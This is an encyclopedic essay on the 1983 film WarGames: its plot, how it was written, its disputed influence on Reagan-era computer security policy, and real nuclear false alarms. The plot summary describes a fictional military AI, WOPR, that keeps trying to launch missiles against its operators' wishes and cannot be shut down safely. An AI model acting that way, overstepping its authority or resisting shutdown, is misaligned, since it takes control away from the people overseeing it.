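# WarGames (1983) and its lesson that "the only winning move is not to play"

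## The film: its story and how it was written

*WarGames* is a 1983 American thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. John Badham directed it, and Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes wrote it. The computer, WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), abandons its war in the last scene, saying that "the only winning move is not to play." People still quote the line as advice about nuclear weapons, and lately about the race to build advanced AI. Ronald Reagan watched the film on its opening weekend, and histories of US computer security often begin with that screening.

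### The story

The film opens with a surprise drill in which Air Force officers in underground missile posts receive what looks like a real order to launch. Launching takes two people, each turning a key, and many of the officers refuse to turn theirs. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, concludes that people are the unreliable part of the system. Senior officials then transfer the job of responding to a Soviet attack "from fallible humans" to a computer, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *WarGames* entry puts it. The computer, WOPR, continuously plays simulated wars and learns from them. It can now complete a launch without a person's approval.

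David Lightman, a Seattle high-school student played by Matthew Broderick, wants an unreleased game from a company in Sunnyvale, California, so he has his home computer dial telephone numbers there until other computers answer. One of them offers a list of games ranging from chess to "Global Thermonuclear War". Two older hackers tell him that programmers often leave themselves a private "backdoor" password. The first title on the list, "Falken's Maze", leads David to Stephen Falken, an early AI researcher. The password is Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son and also Falken's name for the computer. David starts Global Thermonuclear War, takes the Soviet side and targets American cities.

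WOPR puts the simulated attack on NORAD's screens, where the staff take it for a real one. David breaks the connection, but this interrupts the game only briefly. WOPR is trying to win and cannot tell the game from reality, so it keeps sending NORAD false reports of bomber flights and submarine movements. The literary scholar Naomi Mandel (2021) argues in *Is this a game, or is it real?* that the film plays with this distinction and even questions whether it matters. It matters a good deal in the plot, because NORAD responds to the false reports by raising its DEFCON level. DEFCON is the US military's scale of alert, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way.

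The FBI arrests David and takes him to NORAD, where McKittrick won't believe that a schoolboy acted alone. David escapes and, with his classmate Jennifer Mack, finds Falken living under another name on an island off Oregon. We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) describes Falken as a recluse since his son's death, both horrified by the uses of his work and resigned to them. He thinks nuclear war is inevitable, and as futile as tic-tac-toe between two experienced players. The teenagers persuade him to come back with them.

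By then WOPR is showing a massive Soviet first strike, and NORAD is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles still in their silos may be destroyed if NORAD waits, but launching on a false alarm would start the war. Falken and the teenagers persuade the officers to hold off until someone confirms an impact, and crews at three bases that should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed.

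The retaliation is off, but WOPR is still playing. It starts finding the launch codes by trial and error, and no one is left in the silos to refuse a launch. The staff can't shut it down, because the system will fire all the missiles if the computer is disabled. David and Falken get it to play tic-tac-toe instead, and David sets the number of players to zero, which GamesRadar singles out as the moment when the scene takes off. WOPR plays itself to draw after draw. It completes the launch codes, then runs through every nuclear war plan it has, and each run ends with the words "WINNER: NONE". It has discovered mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. It calls nuclear war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives up the missiles and proposes chess.

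The characters prevent one launch and the computer calls off another, for different reasons. The officers doubt what the screen shows and wait for outside evidence. WOPR already has the codes, and it stops because it correctly applies a lesson from a children's game to its own war plans within minutes. The famous line applies only to the second case. McKittrick's remedy also looks worse by the end than it did at the start, because when WOPR tries to fire, the silos no longer have officers whose reluctance might have stopped it.

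### From a dying physicist to a hacker

Most of what is known about the writing comes from the people who took part, often speaking twenty-five or more years later. Their memories are good evidence that a meeting took place and roughly what it was about, but much poorer evidence for dates and exact words. Each speaker also has a stake in who is credited with which idea.

By all accounts, the story began with a television programme Lasker had seen about the physicist Stephen Hawking. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalled wondering what would happen if Hawking found a unified theory of physics but could not express it. Hawking would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a juvenile delinquent who was simply too clever for his surroundings. He took the idea to Parkes, his old roommate at Yale. They called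 the story "The Genius", and it involved neither computers nor war when they began their research in 1979.

The Hawking figure, Falken, stayed in the script for a long time. The writers pictured him in a motorised wheelchair and wanted John Lennon to play him. According to Mental Floss's *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, Lasker was describing Falken's face from a magazine cover of Lennon when a friend rang to say that Lasker would have to find a new Falken. Lennon died on 8 December 1980, so the second draft, in which Lasker remembers Falken being an astrophysicist, was still in progress then.

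It is harder to establish who turned the story towards computers. Mental Floss credits Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, who saw a link between bright teenagers who played computer games and hacked, and adults at places like NORAD who watched radar and missile-targeting displays. Lasker told MEL Magazine that the plot clicked when Keith Critchlow, who had worked with Parkes on a documentary, told them that computers could connect over telephone lines. David Scott Lewis, a young Californian hacker whom the writers met through a secretary at a talent agency, said in *Q&A*, an interview with Dennis Fisher, that the story changed direction when they met him. All three men probably contributed, but we can't tell from these recollections in what order.

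The military plot went through several versions too. One had an orbiting defensive laser controlled by an intelligent program, the Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, or "Uncle Ollie". The writers dropped it as too speculative. Lewis told Fisher that the space weapons had been his idea.

Lewis is also the clearest example of a witness whose account has changed. In 2008 he told VentureBeat that he had dined with the writers in early 1979, and he gave Fisher much the same date. But he told MEL Magazine that they met around the time of "the whole Reagan/Star Wars thing". That cannot be right, because Reagan announced his missile-defence plan in March 1983, less than three months before the film opened. Lewis also says that David Lightman is mostly him, while Lasker says that "some of what Broderick's character" does comes from what Lewis did. Lasker's version is safer, since he helped to create the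 character and, according to Mental Floss, he and Parkes consulted other hackers too.

### What the writers learned, and what they made up

The hacking is arguably the most authentic part of the film. *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes the trick at the centre of the film's plot. A program dials every number in an area and lets each ring twice. If a modem answers, the program records the number, and the hacker calls back later. Hackers called this demon-dialing. Lewis told VentureBeat that the usual name today, "war dialing", comes from the film. He also recognised his own habits in the scenes where David searches a library for clues to Falken's password. The zero-player setting in the tic-tac-toe scene also came from the hackers, according to Mental Floss.

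The writers doubted that anyone could reach NORAD's computer by dialing, because they assumed a military computer would have no connection to the public telephone system. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank in Santa Monica, and its press office sent the pair to Willis Ware, who headed computer science there. Ware had warned in a 1967 paper that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move around the system. By Kaplan's account, he had also helped design NORAD's software. He told the writers that the machine was closed in principle, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialed the right number could get in.

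Kaplan's book puts this conversation in 1980, but in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations he put it in 1982 or 1983. The later date is a small slip, since by then the writers would hardly have needed the reassurance. Lasker tells the same story in his own words, but his account may not be independent of Kaplan's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change* records that Kaplan interviewed Parkes, so the book's version may well come from the same two listeners. Ware's paper is stronger evidence. It shows that he held the general view years before anyone thought of the film, though it does not show that NORAD's officers really left a port open.

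The plot needs more than an open port. WOPR stores games, generates the pictures on NORAD's screens and controls the missiles, so one password gives access to all three. Ware's remark makes the break-in plausible, but the screenwriters had to invent the rest of the plot.

NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, encouraged the film's argument about people and machines. Lasker and Parkes joined a tour of the command's base in Colorado, and Hartinger took them for a drink. In Lasker's account in MEL Magazine, Hartinger loved the message that humans should stay in the loop, complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take them out to speed things up, and said he slept well knowing he was in charge. Mental Floss quotes a shorter version that includes the enthusiasm and the remark about sleeping well, but not the complaint. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Hartinger liked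 the script's theme. The claim that the Pentagon was pushing to automate his decisions is much larger, and here it rests only on Lasker's memory of a conversation in a bar. Hartinger became the model for General Beringer, the film's cigar-chewing commander.

Accounts also differ on how the writers got on that tour. Badham said in an interview, *John Badham's Tides of War* (2012), that they got into NORAD through the White House, because Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans. Lasker credits Duncan Wilmore, an Air Force information officer who let them tag along with some VIPs. Lasker was on the tour, which took place before Badham joined the film. He also says they did most of their research in 1979, before Reagan took office. The film's credits list a Duncan Wilmore in the small role of Major Lem.

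WOPR is fictional. In 1983 no computer had replaced American missile crews, who still turned keys in pairs. The designers based the cabinet on old tabulating machines and military furniture, and a member of the film crew sat inside it typing on an Apple II. NORAD's real control room was far duller than the set, as Lasker noticed on the tour. The filmmakers made the computer talk for cinematic effect, and Lewis told VentureBeat that nobody used speech synthesis that way or needed it. John Wood, who plays Falken, recorded the voice by reading the lines backwards, so that each word sounded flat and separate.

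Badham said he coined the name WOPR because he found the name of the real American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, boring and uninformative. He wanted a name that suggested both the Whopper hamburger and something going "whop". According to a popular but unconfirmed story, the name was meant to mock a real NORAD computer called BURGR, or BRGR. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *WOPR* article traced that story to the trivia page of a film database. Wikipedia's editors could find neither what the letters stood for nor any sign that NORAD had owned such a machine.

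### A new director, and the reception

Universal gave up the project because its executives did not believe anyone was interested in computers, Badham told MovieWeb in *Director John Badham chimes in on the 25th Anniversary Edition*. United Artists took it on with Martin Brest as director. Brest wanted a darker film, quarrelled with Lasker and Parkes over the script and had them removed. He then lost the job himself after twelve days of shooting, according to TCM's *WarGames* article. Badham replaced him, went back to a draft by Lasker and Parkes that nobody at the studio had read, and rehired them. He also reshot the scene in which David changes a school grade, because the actors had played it like conspirators and he thought a boy who could do such a thing would be enjoying himself.

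The film opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. It cost $12 million, took about $125 million worldwide and earned three Academy Award nominations, including one for the screenplay. Mental Floss reports that audiences on the first weekend applauded the line about not playing. The critic Roger Ebert, in *WarGames movie review & film summary*, called the ending wonderful, but took the film's message to be that sooner or later one of these confident machines will blow everyone up. He added that he found the film convincing about computers but was not calling it accurate. Badham took a similar view of the message. He told *American Film*, in remarks that TCM reprints, that the picture was about technology taking over, and that the danger grows with the authority people delegate to computers. A viewer in 1983 could thus see the film as a warning against nuclear war or as a warning against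 letting machines decide on it. Hartinger had endorsed the second warning over drinks.

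## What documents show about the film's effect on US computer policy

The usual account of how *WarGames* changed government policy comes from Fred Kaplan, in the first chapter of *Dark Territory* and more briefly in a New York Times article, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting on nuclear arms talks, he asked whether anyone had seen it and described the plot in detail to the lawmakers and others present. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Kaplan says the question set off a string of memos, working groups and studies that led to NSDD-145, the directive on the security of government telecommunications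 and computers that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. He wrote more than thirty years after the events, so the interviews have the same weakness as the screenwriters' recollections. The documents are better evidence, and the library has published several of them.

### The screening, the question and the answer

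Reagan certainly saw the film. The Reagan Library's list of the films he watched as president includes "War Games" at Camp David on 4 June. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a log of his movements and calls, also records that he watched it that day with his wife, Nancy. It was their third film in three days, after *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*. Lasker had arranged the screening. He told MEL Magazine that he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call her, and rang her office the next day.

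Reagan did not mention the film in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for the weekend, which covers riding, a thunderstorm and a barbecue at the secretary of state's house. He left out the other two films as well, so we can infer very little from the omission.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembered that the film was sobering and that the room was silent when it ended. He told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan broke the silence by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could because he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring top of a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone. Her question is very close to the one that Kaplan says her husband asked four days later. Both may well have asked it, since it is the obvious question, but the wording of one recollection may also have come from the other.

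The Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) support much of Kaplan's account of the meeting on 8 June. He says sixteen members of Congress attended, and a staff memo written that day lists sixteen. The list of participants also includes Vessey. One minor discrepancy is that Kaplan places the secretary of state at the meeting, while the list names his deputy. The agenda covered the recent economic summit at Williamsburg and a new American position in the strategic arms talks. It also set aside twenty minutes for open discussion, enough time for Reagan to describe the film. Staff prepared these papers before Reagan spoke, so we wouldn't expect them to mention *WarGames*.

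Before Kaplan, the journalist Lou Cannon described Reagan recounting the plot to the congressmen in a 1991 biography, and Weinberg also says that Reagan brought the film up with them. The retelling is therefore well supported, but the exchange with Vessey depends much more heavily on Kaplan.

Vessey's answer, the best-known sentence in the story, is harder to date. Kaplan says it came "one week later", and a week after the meeting was Wednesday 15 June. Reagan spent that morning addressing a convention of parents and teachers in Albuquerque. The White House log shows him back in Washington in the late afternoon, meeting the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and several others, but it lists no meeting with Vessey that day. If the two men spoke in person at all, a more likely occasion is the National Security Council meeting Reagan held the next morning, because the chairman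 of the Joint Chiefs normally attends those. None of this refutes Kaplan, whose date may be approximate.

### Who rewrote Carter's directive, and when

When Reagan asked his question, there was already a presidential policy on protecting telecommunications, PD-24, which Jimmy Carter had issued in 1977. NSDD-145 replaced it. The most useful evidence of how the replacement began is a routing sheet (a cover note for passing papers around an office) that a CIA official sent to the agency's deputy director on 7 September 1983. An early draft of the new directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), was attached to the sheet.

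According to the CIA official, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group to rewrite PD-24. Its members came from the Defense, Commerce and Treasury departments, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. They first met on 29 August. The NSA had prepared a draft for review, and the members received the attached version at a second meeting on 6 September.

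The official warned the deputy director about two features of the draft. It greatly changed the scope of the policy by covering "automated information systems", which meant computers and word processors. It also gave the NSA a role that was already controversial inside the CIA. The official wanted to avoid a repeat of NSDD-97, another telecommunications directive, which the White House had issued without properly consulting the departments it affected.

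The official's internal note about where a draft had come from mentions neither the film nor Reagan's question. This is weak evidence against the film's influence, because a deputy director would have wanted to know if the president had personally started the work. However, the official might not have known that. The film's absence from NSDD-145 is not evidence either way, since a formal directive would be unlikely to cite a film.

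The group first met about twelve weeks after the meeting with the congressmen. That timing fits Kaplan's account, but it fits a rewrite planned in the spring equally well. Records showing why de Graffenreid convened the group would settle the matter. A request from before June 1983 would rule out the film as the origin of the rewrite, and a memo citing the president's question would strongly support Kaplan's account.

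Kaplan's own book gives good reason to think that the work had earlier origins. By his account, Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director under Carter, had his staff look into Soviet eavesdropping. They found that the president's supposedly secure telephone calls passed through microwave transmitters in Maryland, where the Soviets could have intercepted them. NSA analysts were also breaking into Soviet communications, and some realised that the Soviets could do the same to the US. Late in Carter's term, Inman set up a Computer Security Center to test equipment for the whole Defense Department. The order for the center came from the office of an assistant secretary of defense, a post that Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst, held by 1983.

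Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Latham. He and his colleagues had been worrying about the problem for years, as had Willis Ware, the RAND scientist who advised the screenwriters. That explains why Latham could answer so quickly that the problem was worse than the president thought. It also weakens the idea that the film alerted the government to the danger.

Accounts differ somewhat on who wrote the directive. Kaplan calls Latham its main author, while the CIA official describes an NSA draft and a group that a White House staffer had convened. Both could be right about different stages. Under the September 1983 draft, a steering group would choose the chairman of the main committee. The signed version gives the chair to the holder of Latham's post, so his office had gained influence by then.

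The film very probably prompted Reagan to ask about computer security. It is plausible that his question sped up or widened work already under way, because a president's interest gets a bureaucracy to act and because officials added computers to the policy in the months after he asked. But the timing has other explanations. The NSA had its own reasons to want authority over computers, and in August newspapers gave heavy coverage to a real case of teenage hacking.

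The records show that the directive followed the question, but not that the film caused it. Kaplan comes close to claiming that it did when he writes that the question "set off" the process. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* cites Kaplan for the story and calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington". The directive might have been written anyway, because PD-24 was six years old, the machines it dealt with were changing fast, and the people who wrote its successor already believed the problem was real.

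Weinberg told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and that they did not change his policies, which sometimes helps the sceptics' case. But he was talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, on which Reagan's views were long settled. The Washington Times (2018) also reports how often Reagan spoke against mutual assured destruction. Reagan had no comparable record on computer security, so a film had more room to influence his policy there.

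### What NSDD-145 ordered

The signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), observes that telecommunications and computing were merging, so a policy that protected only telephone lines and radio links no longer made sense. It warns that foreign nations already made extensive use of the technology for exploiting such systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It does not mention bored teenagers like David. It does, however, tell officials to concentrate at first on computers connected to telecommunications, the weakness David exploits in the film. That priority could reflect the film, but anyone extending a telecommunications policy to computers would also begin there.

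Reagan put a steering group of senior officials, led by his national security adviser, in overall charge. He also created the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, which sat below the steering group. The holder of Latham's post would chair the committee, and NSA staff would serve as its permanent secretariat. The secretary of defense would carry out the policy, with the director of the NSA doing most of the work on his behalf as "national manager". The director could examine government systems for weaknesses, review and approve all security standards and equipment, and review the departments' security budgets every year.

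The scope of this authority was controversial. Departments had to secure any system that handled classified information. They also had to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information if its loss could harm national security, in proportion to the threat. The reasoning was that harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone collects enough of them. This is true, but it makes the category very hard to limit, because almost any government file might help reveal a secret when combined with others.

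The directive tells the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, but it gives the NSA no power to compel them. The NSA could inspect another department's facilities only with the consent of that department's head. These terms are narrower than Kaplan suggests when he writes that Latham's language would have put every computer in America, "government, business, and personal", under the NSA's gaze.

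Earlier drafts of the directive covered more information than the signed version. In September 1983 the working group wanted to protect government information whose loss could harm the national interest or the rights of Americans. An undated later draft, also titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, keeps that wording, but the signed version refers only to national security. So someone had narrowed the directive before Congress objected to it, but not enough to prevent the objection.

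### How Congress took the NSA's new role away

Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and strong defender of civil liberties, led the opposition in the House. The NSA existed to spy on foreigners, and the law barred it from spying on Americans. Brooks denied that a president could give such an agency a part in Americans' daily lives by signing a directive Congress had never debated.

His case became easier to argue in October 1986, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under NSDD-145 that extended "sensitive" information to economic, financial and other subjects well beyond defence. Companies that sold access to commercial databases feared that the government would try to restrict their customers. The White House withdrew the policy the following spring. The directive's main committee did operate, although MEL Magazine mistakenly reports that it was never formed because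 of privacy concerns. Critics objected to what officials were already doing as well as to what they might do.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 settled most of the argument by making the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for security standards on federal computers that held unclassified information. The NSA could advise but would no longer be in charge. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with NSD-42, which kept the director of the NSA as national manager but only for national security systems, such as those that carry classified information or direct military forces.

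If the film helped produce NSDD-145, its effect was partly short-lived. Congress reversed the directive's most ambitious part, which covered unclassified computers, after little more than three years. Kaplan himself says the subject then dropped out of high-level politics until the mid-1990s, when officials who had never heard of the directive were shocked to discover the same weaknesses.

### The 414s and the hearings of 1983

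The film's influence on Congress is easier to see, because it reached members directly and in public. The film also coincided with a real case. In the summer of 1983 the FBI traced a series of break-ins to a group of young men in Milwaukee, aged 16 to 22, who called themselves the 414s after the local area code. They had entered about sixty computers, including machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists design nuclear weapons, at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York, and at a bank in Los Angeles.

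Their methods were close to David's. They used home computers and modems, and often got in with standard passwords that nobody had changed. They had started in 1982, before the film came out, so it can't have given them the idea. They also came nowhere near starting a war, since the Los Alamos computer they entered held unclassified material. But reporters had just seen or heard about *WarGames*, and a teenager using a modem to get into a nuclear weapons laboratory's computer was enough to interest them. Newsweek put one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, on its cover in early September.

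On 26 September Patrick testified before a House subcommittee. Its chairman, Dan Glickman of Kansas, opened the hearing with a few minutes of *WarGames* to show that computers needed protecting. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, confirms in MEL Magazine that members saw clips from the film at key committee hearings. Glickman later sponsored the bill that became the Computer Security Act, which took much of the job of protecting computers away from the NSA.

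In a 2008 article on what she calls the "WarGames scenario", the media scholar Stephanie Ricker Schulte argues that the film gave journalists and politicians their framework for discussing computer networks, which they came to see as both a toy for teenagers and a weapon. The networks therefore seemed to need supervision, much as the teenagers did. Her account of how people talked about hacking in 1983 is persuasive, but a study of language can't fully answer whether politicians would have legislated differently without the film.

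### Did the film lead to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act?

No federal offence fitted what the 414s had done, and two of them eventually pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. In October 1984 Congress partly filled this gap with a short computer crime statute inside a much larger crime bill. It covered people who entered computers without authority to obtain classified information or financial records, or who tampered with government machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended the statute to fraud, serious damage and trafficking in passwords, and is still the main federal law on hacking.

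In its 1984 report on the computer crime bill, the House Judiciary Committee cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could automatically dial other computers and get into them, though the committee did not vouch for the rest of the plot.

Popular accounts claim much more. *AMMC #2*, an instalment of a film newsletter, says that the film "directly led to" the 1986 Act, and that Reagan was so frightened that he called a meeting four days later to discuss the film's implications for national security. The briefing papers show that the meeting was about an economic summit and arms control. The claim about the Act has more merit, but it leaves out earlier legislation. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, six years before the film, and several states had already passed laws of their own. Congress had lacked urgency until the film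 and the 414s together supplied it in 1983. Their effects are almost impossible to separate, because the press described the hackers in terms of the film and Glickman showed the film at the hackers' hearing.

It is fair to say that *WarGames* helped pass the 1984 statute. Its link to the 1986 Act is more indirect, since by then legislators were extending an existing law and dealing with fraud and password-selling, which have little to do with the film.

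David Scott Lewis, the hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both the Americans and the Russians took their weapons systems further offline and put more humans in the loop. Nothing in NSDD-145 or the computer crime laws supports this claim. They cover who may enter a computer and who must protect the information in it, but contain no rule about how much a computer may decide. Washington responded to the film's portrayal of hacking, and General Hartinger's worry that the military would take people out of nuclear decisions to save time played no part in any of these measures.

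## What false alarms and simulations show about computers in nuclear decisions

Several times in 1979 and 1980, while Lasker and Parkes were working on their story, NORAD's computers reported a Soviet attack that wasn't happening, with no hacker involved. Most of what we know about these incidents comes from memos that the US government has since declassified. The memos date from within days or weeks of the events, which makes them better evidence than the screenwriters' recollections. But many were written by officials responsible for the warning system, who had reason to sound reassuring.

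### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass missile raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official explanation, mostly in a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. A test scenario had got into the live display by mistake. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one.

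According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed problems within a minute. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Some of their data reached the command posts without passing through NORAD, so the officers could compare it with the data from NORAD. They agreed in under six minutes that the attack was not real.

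Other accounts are more alarming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. It also quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide, who wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in one phone call of 250 missiles and in a second of 2,200, and was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates was recalling what Brzezinski remembered, so the numbers may well be wrong. But according to a headline from another National Security Archive collection, screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's version.

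The State Department's document collection *National Security Policy* records that Brzezinski's deputy at the White House called Brown's memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Carter wrote to Brown that he should have heard about the mistake immediately.

The cause is still uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because software that was testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display. James Hartinger, the general who encouraged the screenwriters, commanded NORAD by the time the investigators finished. He wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that they could not reproduce the failure,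 and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

Of the known incidents, this one most resembles the film. A simulated attack appeared on live screens, and officers ended the alarm by looking for evidence outside the computer displaying it. But unlike the film's computer, NORAD's software was not designed to win a war and could not fire a missile.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

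The next alarms had a simpler cause, a 46-cent chip that began to fail in the spring of 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly changed some of those zeros to 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC told its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Its officers also called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack because the faulty part handled only outgoing messages. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screens began showing missiles too, including 220 land-based missiles that had apparently all landed already. The alarm lasted 32 minutes. *Recent False Alerts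 from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, and *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, both state that officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense.

The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software check that engineers had installed after the first alarm failed to catch the second, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

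One of the first remedies was a permanently open telephone line between the command centres. According to the Pentagon's summary in *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), this would help people override a false alarm more quickly. NORAD later changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. It also installed a screen that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to everyone else.

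### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The best-known false alarm came too late to influence the film. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Relations with the West were very tense. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds had registered on a satellite as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL.

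Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes, but it could not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later. Petrov therefore decided with less outside evidence than the Americans had. He later recalled that it took him 23 minutes to be sure.

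Petrov used his judgement to keep a false report from reaching his superiors as a real one at a very bad moment. The common claim that he saved the world goes too far, because he could not launch anything himself, and Soviet forces were designed mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. His superiors might also have rejected the warning.

### What the averted alarms show about human judgement

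Three famous cases are a poor sample, but Hart and Goldwater give better figures. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next stage, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the stage that would have involved the president. People were evidently good at rejecting false warnings, which they did every few days.

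However, all of those warnings were false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record, so we can't learn from these cases how quickly people would recognise a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped if a real attack had followed a burst of bad data.

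The record of false alarms also has a selection problem, because nobody would be studying one today if an officer had believed it and a war had followed. Conditions in 1979 and 1980 were also fairly favourable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officers might have reacted more drastically in a crisis, or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at the time. Petrov stayed calm in a tense period, which is some evidence against this, but only from a single case.

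The official verdicts conflict. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Jack Brooks, who later challenged NSDD-145, had requested the report in December 1980. GAO (1985) later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, sides with the senators and considers the stories of near-misses exaggerated. The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. Starting a bomber's engines is far short of dropping a bomb, but it is a reaction to a supposed attack, and Soviet officers might have detected it and responded.

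McKittrick, the film's engineer, sees people who hesitate as a defect. The false alarms are only partial evidence against his view, because they did not test the kind of hesitation that worries him. The film's missile officers refuse a launch order that appears genuine, whereas the officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted a warning, and no launch order ever reached a missile crew. If deterrence requires the other side to believe that crews will obey, McKittrick has identified a real problem. But his solution also removes the people who might notice that an order is based on a mistake, and mistakes were common in the real incidents.

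The Americans who assessed false alarms mostly compared one source of data with another, which a program could also do. They needed independent sensors and permission to wait. Only Petrov's decision depended heavily on a hunch, so the record doesn't show that human intuition is better than a computer.

### Launch procedure, Perimeter and the case for automation

The American system in 1980 let people take reversible steps quickly and reserved irreversible ones for the president. SAC could start its bombers' engines on an ambiguous warning because it could also tell the crews to switch them off. Only the president could order a launch, and missile crews then had to carry out the order.

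The weakness of this arrangement is that the president may have only minutes to decide. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how the Air Force planned a missile force that it could launch within minutes. A Soviet land-based missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner and destroy radars and command posts. Gates estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became part of American war plans. A president with five minutes to respond to a warning of a large attack still makes the decision, but may be able to do little more than accept what the computer reports.

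The Soviet Union was more worried about losing its leaders. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could launch a semi-automatic strike if nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership had failed. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was uneasy that so few people and so much automation controlled a launch. It is hard to establish how long Perimeter operated, and in what form, without Russian records.

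Like WOPR, Perimeter replaced most of the chain of command. But it required actual explosions, the kind of evidence Falken tells the officers to wait for. It arguably even made launching on warning less tempting, because Soviet leaders who expected to be avenged had less reason to act on an uncertain report.

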